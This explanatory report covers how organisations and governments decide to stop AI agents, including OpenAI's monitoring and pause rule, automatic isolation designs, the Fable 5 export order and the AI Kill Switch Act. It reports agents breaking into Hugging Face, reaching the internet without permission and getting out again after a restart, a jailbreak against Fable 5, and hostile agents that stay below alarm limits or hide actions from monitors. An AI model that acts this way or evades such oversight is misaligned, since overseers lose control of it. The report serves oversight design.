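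Incentives can also reflect how much more harm one kind of mistake does than the other. In the phishing trial, Bono awarded analysts four points for catching a malicious email and one for correctly clearing a harmless one. A company could weight its performance reviews similarly, as long as it still penalizes staff for stopping every flagged agent.

The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for rehearsals. Participants fixed 28% of the hidden bugs in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had performed. Everyone received this feedback, so practice alone may explain some of the gain. Participants' confidence remained a poor guide to whether they had found the bug.

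Alertness after a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when an ordinary task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a company should not rely on a failure last month to keep people alert. Better programmers fixed more bugs, while frequent users of AI agents did no better than others, so the retailer should value knowledge of its databases above enthusiasm for AI when choosing a deputy.

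A rehearsal should include the conditions in which people are likely to fail. The retailer could hold one at night, with the duty manager out of reach and an AI-drafted report that wrongly says the copy is authorised. Some rehearsals should have an innocent explanation, or staff will learn that stopping is always correct. The exercise should have a real deadline, because CSET warns that mishaps remain possible even where organisations have reduced automation bias, especially when people are under stress. The deputy should also use the actual controls to revoke a dummy agent's key. One participant in Horstmann and colleagues' study left the robot on because she was not sure how to operate it.

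## Deciding which stops need a human and which should be automatic

The retailer's decision page names a decider, a deputy and a deadline, but it works only if somebody reads it and acts. A company that finds this too weak can require staff to stop a system whenever they are in doubt. It can also install a control that stops the system automatically.

| Grade | What happens after a flag | What happens if nobody responds |
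|---|---|---|
| Advice | Staff receive a warning or a recommendation | The system keeps running |
| Default-to-stop rule | Staff must stop the system unless they can show that the flag is false | The system keeps running, although staff have broken the rule |
| Enforced control | The control stops the system | The system stays stopped |

A default-to-stop rule is much stricter than advice while staff are at their desks, but it has the same effect as advice if everyone is asleep.

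### What advice cost Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US stockbroker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order-routing software cost it more than $460 million. The software did not use AI, but like an AI agent it acted much faster than the people watching it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

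According to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused an old setting, and on that server the setting still switched on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function was supposed to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled a customer's order. But Knight had since moved the counter that triggered the stop, so the function kept sending orders.

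From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Over the next 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening, but the program they were watching sent no alerts, fell behind when trading was heavy and did not show the limits that applied. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these built up evenly, they passed the limit within a second, and a limit 50 times higher would have stopped the router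 within a minute had it been able to block orders.

Technical staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started the old function on those servers too. The SEC concluded that Knight had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. US rules already required brokers to have controls designed to block orders above a preset limit, so the regulator had decided that warnings to staff were not enough for this danger.

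OpenAI also had warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several of them or failed to act on them. In late May, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. As at Knight, nobody used the warning to stop the system, though it came well before the damage.

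### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026, OpenAI described how its new monitoring of its own research leads to a pause:

1. Classifiers read the model's internal activity, much as Raghav's probe did, for every *token* (a word or part of a word) that the model produces.
2. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computing power than the last. These examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events.
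3. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the monitoring detecting the activity.
4. The teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the flag is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

OpenAI's rule requires anyone who wants a test to continue to show that nothing is wrong. If the rule were only advice, an engineer who wanted to stop the test would have to persuade colleagues that something was wrong. The test therefore pauses when people are unsure, whereas uncertainty at Knight let trading continue for 45 minutes.

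Much depends on what counts as conclusive. After the alert on 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced the activity to a test and let it continue. A tired team might accept the same explanation under the new rule. But an activity can be part of an approved test and still exceed the test's limits. The retailer's engineer has a similar problem, because the approved migration doesn't explain the unknown account.

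Under the rule, people still have to do the pausing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company was working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if staff did not answer a page within a short time. That would close the gap in the table's last column, and staff who answered could still prevent a needless stop. In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described four automated layers of monitoring followed by a human response. The company eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

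OpenAI estimates that monitoring at this level adds about 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between workloads. The company requires it for training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It extended the requirement to all tool use by Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities. A retailer with one coding agent would probably spend less by checking a few dangerous actions than by examining every token.

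Half an hour may also be too long. At Knight, a 30-minute deadline counted from the first email would have expired at 8:31, an hour before the market opened. Counted from the opening, it would have allowed two thirds of the bad trading, or about $300 million of the loss if losses built up evenly. At the retailer, 30 minutes from the alert at 02:05 would end at 02:35, 21 minutes after the deadline on the engineer's page. If the threat were real, those 21 minutes would cost $2.1 million. The rule would have suited the Hugging Face incident better if, as OpenAI estimates, the page had come more than a day ahead.

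### The case for stopping without a human

Some industries use automatic stops that don't wait for a person to decide. Gruetzemacher gives three examples: stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, protective equipment disconnects parts of an electricity grid when its frequency moves too far from normal, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety measurement passes its limit. In each case, engineers or regulators chose the limit in advance, and the stop takes effect before anyone has worked out the cause.

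Human approval can be impractical when a system must be isolated quickly. In *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026) explain that a defence system in an electricity network may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds to prevent failures from spreading, while authorising that step takes minutes or longer. They call this mismatch the "governance latency gap". Where it exists, a defence system that waits for approval will act too late.

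An automatic stop still depends on human judgement, but people exercise it earlier. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that authority moves from the person on duty to those who design the system and set its limits. This makes it harder to say who is responsible if the isolation causes a blackout, because nobody ordered it at the time. Whoever sets the limit should therefore record in advance why crossing it justifies a stop, what harm a needless stop would cause and who approved the rule.

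The comparison with reactors has limits. Instruments can measure a reactor's temperature and pressure, and engineers have studied for decades what happens when a reactor shuts down. A flag about an AI agent is often a classifier's estimate of what some text means. The comparison works better for things software can count, such as the customer records leaving the company, the keys an agent has created or the money it has spent.

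### When the automatic stop causes the damage

An automatic stop can shut down something that was working properly. In *SecODD*, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026) consider a case much like the retailer's. An AI agent that defends a company's network sees a critical server renaming files in bulk, which is typical of ransomware. It cuts the server off from the network, ends users' sessions and freezes an account that the server's software needs. But the renaming is part of an approved migration, so the agent has interrupted a service that customers were using.

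In this hypothetical scenario, the logs are complete, a human can override the defending agent in time, and the company can reverse the isolation. The problem is that nobody has told the agent about the migration. Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to giving advice when information about planned changes is missing or out of date. They would also require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything, and withdraw its authority after repeated false alarms on the same kind of system.

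These remedies belong to a wider scheme borrowed from driverless cars, which may drive themselves only under stated conditions. A company declares which systems the defending agent may act on, at what times, with what data and by what means. The agent then works in one of four states:

- *Advisory*: it proposes an action and a human approves it.
- *Reversible*: it acts alone, but only in ways that staff can undo within a set time.
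- *High-impact*: it takes serious steps that people have authorised in advance and must review afterwards.
- *Halt*: staff have suspended it and reduced its powers to a minimum.

Advance authorisation can still go wrong in the high-impact state. In Kang and colleagues' other scenario, maintenance leaves a server's clock slightly wrong, so employees' one-time login codes stop working. The agent mistakes the failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation, which locks out legitimate users. Kang and colleagues would now require two people to approve this step. The agent could meanwhile slow down login attempts or ask for further proof of identity.

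However, the rule about planned changes would leave the retailer exposed. The company approved the migration for "this week", so an automatic control that only gave advice during migrations would not stop anything itself all week. An outsider who knew the schedule could steal the database that week. It would be safer to exempt only the account and key that the migration needs. That requires a more precise approval, which would also have answered most of the engineer's questions at 02:05.

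Microsoft sells automatic isolation that avoids some of these problems by limiting what it can affect. Its security software can cut a workstation off from the network while keeping the machine connected to the security service. The software isolates a device only when it detects with high confidence that an attacker has compromised it. Microsoft says it keeps this threshold at 99% precision, which means about one isolation in a hundred would be a mistake. The isolation has a time limit, and staff can end it sooner.

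In an incident at the sales company QNET, the software isolated a workstation 128 seconds after first detecting an attack, without any action by staff. It spent 102 of those seconds combining the evidence and choosing a response. Microsoft saw no further malicious activity. This is a vendor's account of one success. The user had opened the malicious file between 08:30 and 09:22, and the alarm came at 09:23, so the 128 seconds don't include the delay before detection.

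A precision of 99% also doesn't measure how many attacks the software misses. The retailer's isolation is worthwhile at a probability of about 1%, so a control that required near certainty would have let the coding agent keep copying. Microsoft has reason to be stricter, because it makes the decision for many customers and cannot know what each machine is doing. A company that sets the rule for its own agent can act on weaker evidence, provided the stop causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

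Researchers have also shown that attackers can turn automatic defences against their owners. A company therefore needs to protect its automatic controls and limit the damage someone could do by deliberately triggering them.

### Which rules software can enforce

A rule has to be precise before software can enforce it. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes six criteria for deciding whether a control should act while an agent is running. The table applies them to two rules the retailer might want.

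| Criterion | "Send no customer data to an unlisted account" | "Do nothing against the company's interests" |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the harm | The control must act first, because nobody can recall leaked data | Varies |
| What software can observe beforehand | The data, the destination and the list | Very little of the agent's purpose |
| Precision of the rule | Exact | Open to interpretation |
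| Judgement required | Little | A great deal |
| Reversibility of the agent's action | Very low | Varies |
| Clarity of the record | A log entry for each blocked transfer | Often disputed |

The rule about unlisted accounts is a strong candidate for automatic enforcement, while the other rule should guide design, training and human review. Koch's own example is an agent that buys supplies. Software can easily restrict it to approved vendors or hold any purchase above €5,000 until a person agrees, but can't reliably make the agent rank suppliers fairly. By default, Koch would send ambiguous decisions with serious consequences to a human.

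Under the €5,000 rule, software blocks the purchase automatically, and only a person can release it. If nobody answers, the purchase doesn't happen, but a missed purchase is usually a much smaller problem than an unauthorised one.

Under Koch's criterion of reversibility, the harder an agent's action is to undo, the stronger the case for blocking it in advance. The criterion doesn't cover whether staff can undo the stop, which also matters. The best candidates for automation are stops that staff can easily undo and that prevent actions nobody could undo, such as a control that blocks an agent from sending out customer data. If neither the action nor the stop could be undone, a precise rule isn't enough, and the company needs to decide beforehand whether a wrong stop or a missed one would be worse.

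An enforced rule also depends on accurate information. If the retailer's list of accounts is out of date, the control will block legitimate transfers every night until someone corrects the list or, more dangerously, switches the control off. Koch proposes that every control have a specified record to produce and a named owner, who would be responsible for such corrections. These proposals come from a design exercise, and Koch has not tested whether companies that use the criteria have fewer incidents.

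When a rule depends on recognising harmful behaviour, enforcement is only as good as the detector. Koch cites tests in which leading AI models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on the web. In another study he cites, checking each step reduced harmful tool calls by an average of 65% when the agent was under attack, a large improvement that would still let about a third through. Axios reports that Anthropic has concentrated more on testing whether its monitors can spot sabotage than on shutting systems down automatically. That order is sensible, although a simple rule about unlisted accounts does not have to wait for better detectors.

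The timing of the control also matters. A check in the harness can refuse a tool call before it runs, but OpenAI's monitoring for companies that build on its models runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitoring stops the request. Stopping the request does not undo the action, and the customer has no general way to resume the conversation. The retailer should not rely on such a service to prevent a leak, and should plan for the agent stopping partway through a job.

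### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents and authorised escalation against adversaries. Staff can reset a circuit breaker once they have investigated, but should keep each step of an escalation in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

Gruetzemacher also sorts incidents into three classes of severity. The mildest need measures that affect no more than one data centre, such as an automated kill switch or the isolation of one system. More serious incidents need restrictions on networks or computing infrastructure. For the most serious, authorities would shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Circuit breakers are poorly suited to this last class because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher allows a possible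 exception, with an extreme threshold, for incidents that have left people unable to carry out a response.

But the operator, like the retailer's engineer, may not know the cause, and the framework does not cover detection or verification. Waiting to classify the incident would give up the speed that makes a circuit breaker useful.

The operator can avoid this problem by basing the choice on the effects of the stop instead of the cause of the agent's behavior. Software can revoke a single key immediately, because doing so causes little disruption and is reversible whether the agent is confused or hostile. A person should decide whether to shut down every agent in the company, since that is disruptive in either case. Gruetzemacher's framework is compatible with this approach, since isolating a single system is among its mildest responses to an adversary.

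Gruetzemacher's reasons for treating adversaries differently still apply after the first step. A hostile agent that learns the limit may stay just below it, or keep triggering the control with harmless transfers until staff lose patience and disable it. People therefore have to look for behaviour that the automatic rule doesn't cover, and they should find out why when several alarms in a row seem false.

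Gruetzemacher adds that a circuit breaker, like the red button on a factory machine, should stop the system if the breaker itself fails or somebody compromises it. This design suits a coding agent better than a service that patients depend on.

### Isolating first and deciding afterwards

A promising compromise is to isolate a system automatically when staff can reverse the isolation, and to leave shutdown and restart to people. OpenAI uses a version of this for a model that works on long tasks. A monitor follows the whole task and can pause the session if the model seems to be getting around a restriction. The user then reviews what happened and can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

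The compromise works better in some cases than in others.

| Case | What automatic isolation would do | What people would decide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer's coding agent | Block the copy almost as soon as it starts at 01:52 | Whether the account is genuine and the migration can resume | Good |
| Knight's router | Cut it off from the market within about a minute | How to handle customers' orders and when to reconnect | Good |
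| Kang and colleagues' migrating server | Interrupt a service that customers are using | Whether to release the server immediately | Acceptable only if somebody is available |
| OpenAI's agents in early July | Cut off the compromised internal service sooner | Whether testing can resume | Poor if people restart too early |
| An agent that runs a hospital's records | Cut doctors off from prescriptions and test results | Whether the danger justifies any isolation at all | Bad without a tested backup |

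Speed makes a considerable difference at the retailer, because paging the engineer would have stopped the system only at 02:14, about 22 minutes after the copying began. But the monitor's flag alone did not justify immediate isolation, so the automatic rule should require a more specific sign, such as customer data going to an unlisted account.

At the hospital, the compromise fails because ending the isolation does not undo its effects. A doctor can regain access to the records after ten minutes, but a patient may already have received the wrong drug. The company should list in advance the systems whose isolation could cause irreversible harm, and require a human decision before isolating them unless a backup can take over. Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a similar boundary in electricity networks, where automatic defences are typically allowed to block network traffic but need human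 approval to change the equipment's safety settings or operate physical switches.

The human half of the compromise, deciding when to restart, can fail too. After the stop on 5 July, OpenAI's staff resumed testing too soon, and the agents got out again. Automatic isolation would have made that stop faster but would not have improved the decision to restart. If isolation is frequent and usually unnecessary, people may also start approving restarts by habit, as they do with other requests.

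The company also has to decide what happens if nobody reviews the isolation. Microsoft's software eventually releases the workstation, to avoid interrupting somebody's work for long. That is reasonable when most of the danger comes from an attack that staff will soon investigate. But an agent that may be hostile could just wait for an automatic release, so its isolation should last until a person lifts it. A harmless agent may then stay idle all weekend, which is a reason to keep paging people after the stop has taken effect.

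The retailer could write its rule like this:

> If an agent starts sending customer data to an account that is not on the approved list, the cloud host's controls block the transfer and suspend the agent's key, and the harness pauses the agent. The engineer on call and the duty manager receive the relevant log entries. The isolation continues until the duty manager lifts it and records why. No automatic control may shut down the shop or any other agent. The database team is responsible for the approved list and checks it before every migration.

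Under this rule, the engineer's phone would ring shortly after 01:52, and the database would still be inside the company. The engineer would still need to find out who owned the account, and the duty manager would still need a page setting out the competing explanations. But they could wait for the migration manager to wake up, and the page would need to give reasons for letting the agent continue instead of reasons for stopping it.

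## Establishing who may order a shutdown

The retailer can let its engineer revoke a key because it owns the key, the agent and the database. It has no such power over the storage account that received the copy or the servers that run the model. A defender needs a contract or a law that allows them to stop something somebody else owns.

### Company, contract and government

A company may normally stop its own system at any time. Staff still need to know who can act for the company, so the retailer should state in writing that the engineer on call may revoke keys and pause agents, and should specify who may shut down the shop. The main outside limit is the company's promises to others. For example, a developer that switches off a model may break its contracts with customers who depend on it.

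Contracts can also give customers and hosts some power over systems they do not own. A cloud host can suspend a tenant if its terms allow that. TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* reports that some companies are adding clauses that resemble a kill switch to their contracts with AI vendors. The licence in Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical case gave the developer no power to suspend the agent. A better licence would grant that power, require the firm to maintain a way to use it, and settle who pays if the suspension turns out to be unnecessary.

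A government can ask any company to stop a system, but it needs a legal power to require it. Such a power can apply to people who have no contract with the victim. It is also easier to abuse, because a company that distrusts its government usually cannot switch to another, as it could with a cloud host.

### The stop button in European law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers control by the people who run systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. For a hospital records system, a safe state might mean that a backup takes over, so a switch that only cut the power might not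 be enough.

The provider must build these controls into the system. Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)* explains that under Article 26(2), the organisation using the system must appoint overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. That would rule out a duty manager who needs someone else's permission to stop the system. But Article 14 does not specify how much evidence justifies a stop, and it gives no public authority the power to order one.

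These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The National Law Review gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and the trade association Leaseurope gives 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI embedded in products. The retailer's coding agent would probably not count as high-risk even then, but a system the retailer used to screen job applicants would.

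### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way round a model's safeguards, that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive also told the US Treasury Secretary.

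The two sides describe the next day differently. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. An official says the administration had already spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model.

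A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Its main provision, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no basis for the restriction.

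The order took effect immediately and covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not require Anthropic to switch the models off, but the company could not sort its users by nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the reasons for the order. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration of the jailbreak and found that it exposed a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models could find them without any jailbreak. No tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic thought that no developer could make a model completely resistant to narrow jailbreaks. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release any new models.

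Some outside experts agreed. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

### The security case for the order

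The government had reason for concern regardless of how serious this jailbreak was. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards. Fable 5 used the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a broader jailbreak could have given anyone that model's dangerous abilities. At least five companies besides Amazon had called officials before the order.

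Some of the concerns predated Fable 5. Herrera and Nolan cite a report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls. Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list for access to an earlier Mythos model, and the administration suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. Nolan also cites a report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had used Amazon's jailbreak, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations.

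Both sides accepted that the technique existed. They mostly disagreed about *B*, the term in the threshold formula for the net harm that a stop would avoid. Withdrawing Fable 5 would prevent very little harm if other models could do the same work, but it might prevent a great deal if the technique was an early sign that Fable's safeguards would fail more broadly. Anthropic's comparison with other models addresses the first possibility better than the second.

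Officials also gave two reasons for the restriction, which implied different conditions for lifting it. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the jailbreak. But an official told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps within weeks. Anthropic could work on the jailbreak but could not control how quickly the government secured its computers. Because the letter gave no reason, the company could not tell from it what would end the restriction.

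### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met officials over the following days. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed approved organisations, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He cited "significant progress" in the talks and said appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

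Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models and faster reports of serious jailbreaks. Further tests supported Anthropic's original objection. Amazon's report included code showing how to exploit one vulnerability, and all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration.

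The partial release suggests that Commerce could have imposed a narrower restriction on Mythos 5 from the start. Only a limited set of organisations were using it, so a list of approved users might have let defenders keep working while officials examined the risk. This would have been much harder for Fable 5, which was available to hundreds of millions of people.

### Whether using a model is an export

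The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Applying one to every foreign user of an AI model was unprecedented.

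American law also treats some transfers inside the United States as exports. A company that releases controlled technology to a foreign national there makes a *deemed export* to that person's country. The legal dispute is about whether a company releases its technology by letting somebody use a model.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to the model probably is not an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Commerce could reply that a rival might copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (*distillation*). But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with difficulty, and the rules do not treat sharing such a program as a deemed export. The essay also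 notes that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreign nationals from every country.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the government's authority at least plausible. Dangerous answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattacks. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

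Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government on 23 June, asking the court to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Legion's claim to a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it called integral to its platform. Commerce lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. A company under such an order has good reason to negotiate instead of suing, since a lawsuit may outlast the restriction and antagonise the officials who can end it.

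### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), a bill now before Congress, would create a shutdown power designed for AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The main provisions below come from the sponsors' text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

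| Question | What the bill provides |
|---|---|
| Which systems? | AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power |
| Which companies? | Those that operate such a system, offer it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
| What must they be able to do? | Stop the model answering, end or suspend users' access, and shut the system down |
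| Who can order a stop? | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence |
| What must the Secretary find? | That a "covered incident" has occurred |
| How far may the order go? | As far as is proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident |
| Who reviews it? | The Secretary, if the company petitions within 48 hours; a federal appeals court, if it petitions within 60 days |
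| What is the penalty for disobeying? | Up to $20 million a day |

A covered incident can be interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, or a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor. It can also be unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage, or a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. Examples of such a scenario include a system removing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

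This definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because it doesn't require that control be difficult to regain or that any harm has occurred. If the retailer's coding agent ran on a large enough model and was pursuing an aim of its own, it could meet the definition while copying a single database. The proportionality requirement would then matter a great deal, since the Secretary might reasonably order the developer to suspend one account but not to withdraw the model.

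The bill is narrow in other respects. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the Hugging Face break-in began in a security test. The government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but Congress could settle this in the bill's text. Colgan and colleagues' hypothetical firm would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it, and ordering the developer to act would not help.

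The bill would probably not have authorised the June order either. Amazon found the jailbreak through testing, nobody had shown that it caused deaths or large losses, and a person who misuses a model has not lost control of it. But the bill would leave export controls in place, so passing it would not prevent a similar order.

Other federal proposals would go further. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) treats theft of a model's weights, loss of control and deception of the developer as critical safety incidents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, whereas the MONITOR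 Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, such as the companies that agents broke into during tests.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

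### Who should hold the power

Supporters of an emergency power argue that the government should not have to depend on a company's willingness to act. Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models, according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report that his office republished. Moran says the aim is to keep humans able to control the technology they build.

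Some critics of the June order accept this argument. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, rejects the government's account of the jailbreak but thinks the White House must be able to have a model taken offline for a good reason, with some deference in an emergency. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had himself called for a power to block dangerous models. According to Rozenshtein, he wanted this power to rest on third-party assessments and to include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

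Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, doubt that the proposals are ready. They find it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The Kill Switch Act does name a decision-maker, the Secretary, who must consult two other officials but can issue the order even if both object. The company's first appeal also goes to the Secretary, and it fails without explanation if the Secretary does not reply within five days.

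The June order shows why an independent check matters. The administration was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions, and the Defense Secretary publicly celebrated the export controls. An official told Axios that other models were exempt because they did not reach the level of Mythos. That would be a legitimate distinction if true, but Commerce published neither a standard nor a comparison, so outsiders could not tell whether the government had singled out Anthropic for its model's abilities or for its politics.

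A statute that defines incidents and provides access to a court would still be better than adapting export law overnight. Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States has no standard process for judging these risks and no proportionate remedies. The Kill Switch Act would help with remedies, because it directs the Secretary to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model or disabling one of its capabilities. Getting an independent decision quickly is harder. The bill lets a company go to court immediately, but the order stays in force during the Secretary's review, and the bill sets no deadline for the judges.

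### What an order should state

A government order needs the same reasoning as the retailer's page, but in more detail, because the people it affects cannot simply ask a colleague to explain it. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for much of that reasoning in their letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). They asked what the factual basis for the order was, who had carried out the technical evaluations, and whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, what would end the restriction, and who would decide.

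Lieu, one of the four, introduced a bill five weeks later that answers some of these questions but would not require an order to answer the rest.

| Part of the order | June 2026 letter | Kill Switch Act | What an order should state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | None given | A finding that an incident has occurred, which the Secretary reports to Congress | What happened, what it probably means and how sure officials are |
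| Scope | Two models and all foreign nationals | Action proportionate to the incident | The narrowest stop that would work, and why milder ones would not |
| Duration | "Until further notice" | No limit | An expiry date, and what the company must do to end the stop sooner |
| Appeal | A procedure for licence applications | The Secretary, then a court | Who will hear an appeal and by when |

An order should also describe its expected effect. If Commerce had asked Anthropic how it would comply, officials would have learned that restricting foreign nationals' access meant disabling the models for everyone. They might still have gone ahead, but they would have had to justify a worldwide shutdown.

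An expiry date on an emergency shutdown order lets the government act quickly on weak evidence without keeping a mistaken order in force indefinitely. American judges can issue a temporary restraining order without first hearing the other side, and it normally expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. A shutdown order could work the same way. To renew it, the official would have to present better evidence, which investigators should have by then.

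The public cannot always see all the evidence that justifies a shutdown, because some of it has to stay secret. Publishing a working jailbreak before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Evidence that a foreign group was using a model might come from an informant or an intercepted message, and revealing it could end the government's access to that source.

These reasons are weaker when the government withholds evidence from the company itself. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak. If officials suspected that a group linked to China had used it, Anthropic was well placed to check, because it kept 30 days of customer data from Fable 5 to investigate jailbreaks. Withholding the suspicion may have protected a source, but it would also have made the threat harder to confirm and stop.

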